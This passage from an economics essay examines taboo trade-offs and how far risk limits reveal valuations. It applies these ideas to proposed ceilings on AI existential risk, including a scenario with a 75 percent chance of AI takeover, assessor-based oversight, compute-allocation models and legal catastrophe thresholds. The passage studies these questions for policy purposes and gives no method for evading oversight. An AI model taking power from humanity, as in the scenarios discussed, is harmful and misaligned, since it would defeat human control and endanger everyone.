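| $1 million for the hospital over Johnny | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| The other boy over Johnny | 4.3 | 3.3 |

Readers thought worse of Robert for thinking it over when he had to choose between saving Johnny and saving money, even if he then saved Johnny, but they thought better of him for it when the choice was between Johnny's life and another boy's.

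Officials who weigh lives against money therefore have good reason to hide it. A minister who promises safety at any cost may mean it, or may have compared the costs carefully and want to avoid an outcry, and the promise alone is poor evidence of which. Similarly, the EPA's early decisions on toxic air pollutants were consistent with a hidden price that the law forbade.

Describing the choice differently can reduce the outrage. Tetlock (2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. Robert could point out, for example, that new equipment would save other patients. The transplant experiment doesn't quite show this, because it changed what was at stake as well as the description. But something similar seems to happen outside the laboratory. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, argues, partly from the case of the American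 general George Marshall, that a taboo on a weapon can stop restraining a person when it conflicts with another norm.

### Hidden prices and the right to trade

An economist could take all this to mean that refusals are mostly rhetoric, and that a patient interviewer can find a trade people will accept. Most of the Scots who wanted protection at any cost also named a sum, and many objectors to the wheat gave way when the risk was small enough. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues add that it isn't clear the idea of infinite utility is coherent.

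But a refusal can also express a judgment about who may make a trade. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active students about paying for things such as votes, organs, adoption rights and someone to serve one's prison sentence. These deals outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists, but hardly bothered libertarians, who think consenting adults may trade what they like. Someone who doesn't vote because it is raining clearly doesn't put an infinite value on voting, but may still refuse to sell their vote for $1,000 because they believe nobody has the right to sell one.

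The 31 Scots who wanted the law to protect the wood may have thought the same way. They objected to making its protection depend on donations, so we can't tell from their zeros how much they wanted parliament to spend. Spash (1998), in *Investigating individual motives for environmental action*, criticises this kind of policy for treating citizens as consumers.

Refusing to bargain can raise what people pay. In *The price of not putting a price on love*, McGraw, Davis and colleagues found that people buying for weddings and funerals chose more expensive items, looked less for cheaper ones and were less willing to negotiate. An analyst who inferred how much a family valued a dead relative from the price of the coffin would therefore be partly measuring the family's dislike of bargaining.

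The wheat experiment fits neither interpretation well. It gave people the authority to decide, so concern about who may trade should have mattered less, yet many still objected. If the objections had been only rhetoric, most should have disappeared at 1 in 10 million, but they did not. Probably some people have a very high price and others reject the procedure, and asking about payment does not distinguish the two groups. Neither group's answers support treating a limit's shadow price as the public's valuation. Even people who would trade at some price have given no sign that this price is close to the limit's marginal cost.

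### Polls about AI catastrophe

Recent polls on AI mostly measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, rather than whether they would refuse to trade. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. Of these, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Voters who thought extinction likely but did not name AI may still care a lot about the risk. Some may doubt that politicians can prevent it, and others may have more urgent worries about rent or illness.

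*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at Harvard who had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was between 40 and 60 percent. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. Both figures are estimates of how likely catastrophe is, not of how much risk people would tolerate. Someone who expects a 50 percent chance of catastrophe might accept no more than one in a million, and these questions offered no benefits in exchange for the risk.

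*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) comes closer in method, since it examined both risks and benefits and asked people to explain how they weighed them. But it covered the use of AI for legal tasks, and people rated the severity of the risks at only about 3 out of 5. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates what chance of catastrophe an ideal planner would accept in return for faster growth, but does not survey people.

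A survey modeled on the wheat experiment could put that question to the public. Researchers could offer a definite benefit, such as halving deaths from cancer, and lower the chance of catastrophe in steps from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million. They could also tell some people that a company would decide, and others that a referendum would. If people accepted a much higher risk for the same benefit when a referendum decided than when a company did, part of their refusal would be about who decides.

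## AI: what a ceiling on catastrophe risk would cost and imply

Polls don't show how large a chance of an AI catastrophe people would accept, but forecasters have proposed a figure. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests that the American government could require each leading AI company to keep its existential risk below, for example, 1 percent a month. Existential risk here means the risk that AI permanently takes power from humanity and possibly kills everyone. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would apply the limit to a weighted average of their estimates.

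### Where the 1 percent comes from

The proposal starts from what the United States could achieve alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped, China would need about a year to catch up. Its worked example covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover. Assessments and ceilings could reduce that to around 40 percent while keeping the country ahead of China. With three leading companies, this comes to roughly 1 percent a month each, a figure that anyone can reproduce:

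1. A 40 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of −ln(1 − 0.4), or about 0.51.
2. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months.
3. Dividing 0.51 by 54 gives 0.0095, just under 1 percent per company per month.

The total risk depends on how long the period lasts. If slower progress stretched it to 30 months and each company used its full 1 percent every month, the total would be 59 percent.

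None of these steps uses a sum of money or a value for a life. By the same method, a person who thinks AI is less dangerous would set a stricter ceiling. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent and regulation cuts the hazard by the same proportion, a risk of about 10 percent remains, or 0.2 percent per company per month. This person could do so without caring more about human survival than the AI Futures Project does, simply because they think more safety is achievable.

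The AI Futures Project calls its threshold of 1 percent a month enormously high and compares it with the limit for aircraft, where American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A month has about 730 hours, so the AI threshold is about 14,000 times the aviation rate, for a far greater harm. If both limits were valuations, they would imply that a planeload of passengers is worth more than humanity. The limits probably differ because engineers know how to build aircraft that meet the aviation limit, whereas even 1 percent might be extremely hard for AI companies to meet.

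The ceiling would also depend on what China did. The United States could reciprocate if China adopted similar rules, or relax the threshold if China sped up, so the ceiling is not a hard limit by the cost-change test. But the ceiling's main drawback is a smaller lead over China, so the proposal trades one danger against another and gives little indication of the monetary value of reducing either.

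### A ceiling and a deadline

Two November 2026 papers by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, treat this example mathematically. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), which still cites the August figure of 1 percent a month, fixes the hazard and works out what customers lose. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) fixes what customers may lose and works out how far the risk can fall. The two problems mirror each other, like the coal country's limit on deaths and its floor under income.

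In both models, a company divides its computing power between research on stronger models, safety research and customers. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent, and the total doubles every six months. The hazard per month is

λ = (h + kv)e^(−S)

where h is the hazard of running a model as capable as the current one, k is the hazard of each further gain in capability, v is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2 to S halves the hazard. The figures of 18 months and 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 percent and calls the result the *fitted productivity*.

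The first model has a ceiling of about 1.6 percent per company per month and a deadline, under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Gan chose this ceiling because a simple rule for keeping to it uses up exactly 12 months, so this figure also reflects feasibility. Whether the company can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard of running the final model would be 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down takes 5.8 halvings.
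2. With all computing power in safety research, at the fitted productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months.
3. The deadline leaves 30 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, no policy can keep both promises.

A real policy must also leave some computing power for developing stronger models. Gan proposes that the company spend the first 12 months on safety research alone and then follow its original plan a year late. By then it has four times the computing power, so developing stronger models takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value, and at that minimum the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the services they would have received over five years.

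A regulator who can rule out safety research being less productive than the fitted estimate can meet the same ceiling with a smaller loss, 4.1 percent over five years, after 7.5 months of safety research at the start. An analyst who inferred the regulator's concern for humanity from the size of the loss would wrongly conclude that it had fallen by two thirds, when only the evidence about safety research had improved.

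At the fitted productivity, one plan gives up 4.1 percent of services and lowers the risk by 67 percentage points, to 8 percent. The other gives up about another 9 percent of services and lowers the risk by a further 6 points, to 2 percent. Gan reports lost services and risk side by side and declines to convert one into the other, so the model does not show whether those 6 points are worth the additional loss of services.

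A monthly ceiling also limits the total risk only loosely. If the hazard were at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's plans carry far less risk because most of the danger comes from the last and strongest models, and a company that knows enough about safety to keep those under the ceiling is well below it in earlier months.

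### A budget for lost services

In the second model, customers may lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months at full speed, or about two months' worth. The 4.1 percent loss in the first model is about 11 times as large because it is a share of the five-year total, and computing power grows so fast that most of that total comes late.

Gan finds that the company does best to spend the budget early, because early knowledge protects against every later hazard. It starts by diverting more than a third of its computing power from customers to safety research, then reduces that share over time. Stronger models still arrive on their original dates, and the 12-month deadline is slack. The risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, and the company gives up an average of 0.48 percent of the period's services for each percentage point of reduction.

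The same plan removes nearly half of the total hazard whatever the risk was at the start, so the price of a percentage point depends on what one believes about the danger:

| Risk at full speed | Risk under the budget | Average price per point, as a share of the period's services |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69.4% | 0.56% |
| 75% | 51.0% | 0.48% |
| 25% | 13.8% | 1.02% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 4.8% |

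Serious forecasts cover much of this range. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A regulator who adopts the budget could believe the danger is great and be paying 0.48 percent per percentage point, or believe it is small and be paying ten times as much. We can't tell which from the budget alone, and the same is true of the biodefence spending that Posner considered.

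These prices are averages, not shadow prices. Larger budgets show how quickly the two diverge. In the 75 percent case, with customers paying for all the extra safety research, Gan's results imply the following:

| Budget | Risk | Average price per point | Price per point of the latest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 0.88% | 1.5% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 1.5% | 5.8% |

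The price also depends on what the company may cut. If it can slow its research on stronger models too, the largest budget lowers the risk to 21 percent in Gan's main case, and the latest budget increase costs 2.7 percent per point of risk reduction instead of 5.8 percent.

All these figures rest on judgments about a scenario. If the 12-month pause would cut the risk to 50 percent instead of 40, safety research is less productive than assumed. The 11.5 percent budget then leaves a risk of 58 percent, and the average price rises to 0.68 percent a point. The budget is also a setting of the model, not a government's choice, so even a precise shadow price would not be anyone's valuation.

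### From a value of life to a ceiling

Economists can also start from a valuation and work out how much risk is worth removing. American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) multiplies this by a 1 percent risk of death and gets $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000).

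The 1 percent is roughly Shulman and Thornley's estimate, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, of an American's risk of dying over the next decade from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century of 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 10 percent for AI. These combine to about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so each person's risk is about 1 percent. The same steps give about 0.6 percent for AI alone.

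Shulman and Thornley use this estimate to argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on prevention, even counting only people alive today. This avoids a problem with the usual argument from the value of all future generations, which, much like strict priority, would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They think no democracy would accept such sacrifices.

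On this valuation, Gan's budget looks very small. Suppose AI services during the 18 months were worth as much to Americans as their entire national income, about $127,500 a person. The budget, 0.48 percent of those services, would then be worth about $600 a person, while the one-percentage-point reduction in risk it allows for would be worth $100,000 if the catastrophe would kill everyone. Treating the budget as a valuation would therefore put a life at about $60,000. This is a good argument for a larger budget, but it is weak evidence that any regulator values a life at that amount.

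Jones then calculates how much to spend. In the baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The recommended spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which leaves a risk of about 0.67 percent under the model's formula. Valuing each life at $10 million would thus imply a ceiling at that level for the decade.

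This recommendation is inconsistent with the $100,000 figure. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, while lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000. The mismatch seems to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but includes only one year's cost for ten years of spending. If all ten years were included, the best spending in the baseline case would be zero, and 15.8 percent would be right for a risk of 10 percent, because the model's result depends only on the risk multiplied by the value of life.

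The case for heavy spending still holds for anyone who shares the typical AI researcher's estimate of the risk, which is 5 or 10 percent in the survey medians Jones cites, but it is weaker for someone who believes the risk is 1 percent. Jones's advice to spend at least 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (reported in Gilson 2026), relies on the same model. The correction also changes the ceiling. If the risk starts at 10 percent, the best policy leaves 6.7 percent, most of which no amount of spending could remove. The same $10 million is compatible with ceilings of both 0.67 and 6.7 percent.

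### Whether a marginal value survives at this scale

The $10 million comes from people who accept or avoid very small risks, and it is unclear whether it applies to large ones. Take someone with 40 years to live who consumes $56,000 a year, about the American average. At $10 million, the rest of their life is worth 180 years of consumption, so each year of life is worth 4.5. Suppose also, as Jones does, that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to a person with half the consumption. To avoid a chance p of dying now, this person would give up at most a share z of consumption in every remaining year, where

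z = 4.5p/(1 + 4.5p)

For small risks, z is almost exactly 4.5p, and the person pays $10 million times the risk. For larger risks, they start to run out of money:

| Risk of death avoided | $10 million times the risk | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1% | $100,000 | about $96,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | about $700,000 |
| 50% | $5 million | about $1.6 million |
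| Certain death | $10 million | about $1.8 million |

The usual valuation still works for a 1 percent risk if people can spread the payment over their lives. For a 10 percent risk, the valuation is more than 40 percent too high, and for the 75 percent risk in the AI Futures Project's scenario, it is useless. Jones makes a similar point about a shortcut that assumes spending is small. In the baseline case, the shortcut gives a recommended spending level of 40 percent of GDP, while the exact solution gives 15.8 percent.

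The largest risk people would accept for a benefit is even harder to infer from their choices about small risks. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should stop AI progress that brings both faster growth and a chance of extinction. Under the common assumption that every doubling of income is equally valuable, people would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone for a 50-fold increase in income, as the Stanford Graduate School of Business reports. If people are somewhat more averse to risk, the cutoff falls to 2 percent or less, because the value they get from income then has an upper limit and, beyond some point, no amount of money makes up for more danger. People's choices about tiny risks reveal little about which of these preferences they have. Jones adds that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, since people would then be risking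 lives partly to save lives.

A value of life estimated from the wages of people in dangerous jobs also leaves out people who are not yet born, and those wages can't be used to derive a weight for them. When Jones counts a future population as large as the present one, and values each future life at twice a present one because it has just begun, the recommended spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

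### Thresholds that state no risk

AI companies' safety policies mostly set capability thresholds rather than name an acceptable risk. For example, once a model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, the company must add safeguards before releasing it. One could read such a threshold as an implicit tolerance for risk, because the company accepts whatever danger a model just below it poses.

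To turn that tolerance into a valuation, an analyst would need the probability that the policy leaves out. Suppose safeguards for a model just below the threshold would cost $200 million a year and halve the chance of an attack that kills a million people. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the company is declining to prevent 50 expected deaths at $4 million each. If it is 1 in a million, the company is declining to prevent half an expected death, at $400 million per death. The same written policy therefore looks reckless in the first case and reasonable in the second. Companies may also set a threshold at the level of capability their tests can detect, even if the risk becomes unacceptable at a different level.

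Rules about computing power don't specify a level of risk either. Besides the ceiling, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies could be required to devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to outside customers and 25 percent to published safety research. Another option would bar them from using models less than nine months old for AI research. Auditors could check compliance with such rules more easily than they could check a risk estimate, and a government would find it harder to manipulate the rules to punish a company it dislikes.

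Gan shows that such rules fix the pace of progress, but the risk still depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. In a scenario where safety research achieves nothing, slower progress only means more months with dangerous models. Minimum shares for customers and safety then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and restricting research to older models raises it by 16.8 points. Under other assumptions, the minimum shares lower the risk by as much as 71 points. A legislator could vote for them without a specific level of risk in mind.

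### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

Legal definitions of catastrophe seem to offer a more direct valuation. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per casualty, which looks plausible at twice the usual value of a statistical life.

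But the law does not let casualties and damage be traded off against each other. Its definition covers an incident with 51 serious injuries and no damage but not one with 49 deaths and $990 million of damage, which at $20 million a casualty would be nearly twice as bad as an incident that just reaches either threshold. The law also counts an injury the same as a death, so the $20 million can't be the value of a life even if the two thresholds were equivalent.

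Other definitions give quite different figures. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also used $1 billion but set the number of casualties at 100, which halves the implied value to $10 million a casualty. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which implies roughly $100 million a casualty. The drafters probably decided what counts as a very large incident on each scale separately and picked round numbers, so New York's lower figure is unlikely to mean that its legislators cared half as much about each victim as California's did.

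The thresholds determine which dangers a company must plan for and disclose. A legislature that adopts them has judged incidents of either kind serious enough to justify those duties, but it has not decided how much anyone should spend to avoid one more casualty.

### The four failures applied to an AI ceiling

A regulator who gave survival strict priority would reject a ceiling of 1 percent a month if stopping were safer. Threshold priority at 1 percent is possible, and Gan's first model provides a way to detect it. If safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, the ceiling and the 12-month deadline cannot both be met. A regulator who puts the ceiling first would accept the delay, which under Gan's simple rule is 25 months, or 52 months if research is only a quarter as productive as the fitted value. The AI Futures Project would consider relaxing the ceiling to stay ahead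 of China, so it doesn't give the ceiling absolute priority.

Catastrophe risk is also nonconvex, because people can lose everything only once. Removing 0.1 units of total hazard lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2.6 percentage points if it was 75 percent, but by 7.9 points if it was 25 percent. Suppose each point is worth $1 trillion and removing a unit of hazard costs $40 trillion. Starting from 75 percent, removing 0.1 units costs $4 trillion and gains $2.6 trillion. Removing all the hazard costs $55 trillion and gains $75 trillion. Stopping at 40 percent costs $35 trillion and gains $35 trillion. At these costs, no value per point would make 40 percent the best choice, because a regulator would always do better by removing either all of the hazard or none, but a ceiling could still impose it. If the cost of removing each unit rises enough as less hazard remains, a price can again make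 a middle level the best choice, and Gan's larger budgets suggest that costs do rise steeply.

Pauses are similarly all-or-nothing. Among pauses after which the company resumes its original path, Gan finds that the safest length is either zero or the full 12 months. A short pause can add more exposure to existing models than its safety research removes later. A country that pauses for exactly 12 months may therefore be limited by its lead, and would have paused longer with a longer one. Averaging over many factories smooths out such jumps, but with about three leading companies and one planet, there are too few cases to average over.

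Deep uncertainty affects both where to set the ceiling and whether a company meets it. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 2.9, 0.05 and 0.05 percent. The ordinary average is 1 percent, which equals the ceiling, and the geometric average is 0.2 percent, so the choice of average determines whether the company must slow down. A regulator may also choose well without settling such disputes. Gan considers 13 possible versions of safety research and looks for fixed shares of computing power that do nearly as well in each version as the best shares for that version. In the ten versions where safety research does not also make models more capable, the chosen shares raise the risk by at most 0.28 percentage points over the best option in the same set. A regulator could adopt this rule without knowing how productive safety research is, so the rule would be poor evidence of what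 the regulator believed a unit of safety cost.

Finally, an AI ceiling would be a commitment among rivals. Jones tells Gilson that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, because each reasons that the race will go on whether or not it slows down. If three companies create equal risks and each accepts a ceiling only because the others do, each could rationally pay up to three times what it thinks avoiding its own hazard is worth, like the five countries that cut a pollutant together. The AI Futures Project thinks that companies might reach such an agreement voluntarily if they all trusted the assessors, but that a single defection could restart the race. A company that spent heavily to stay under the ceiling might therefore be paying mainly to keep the others in the agreement.
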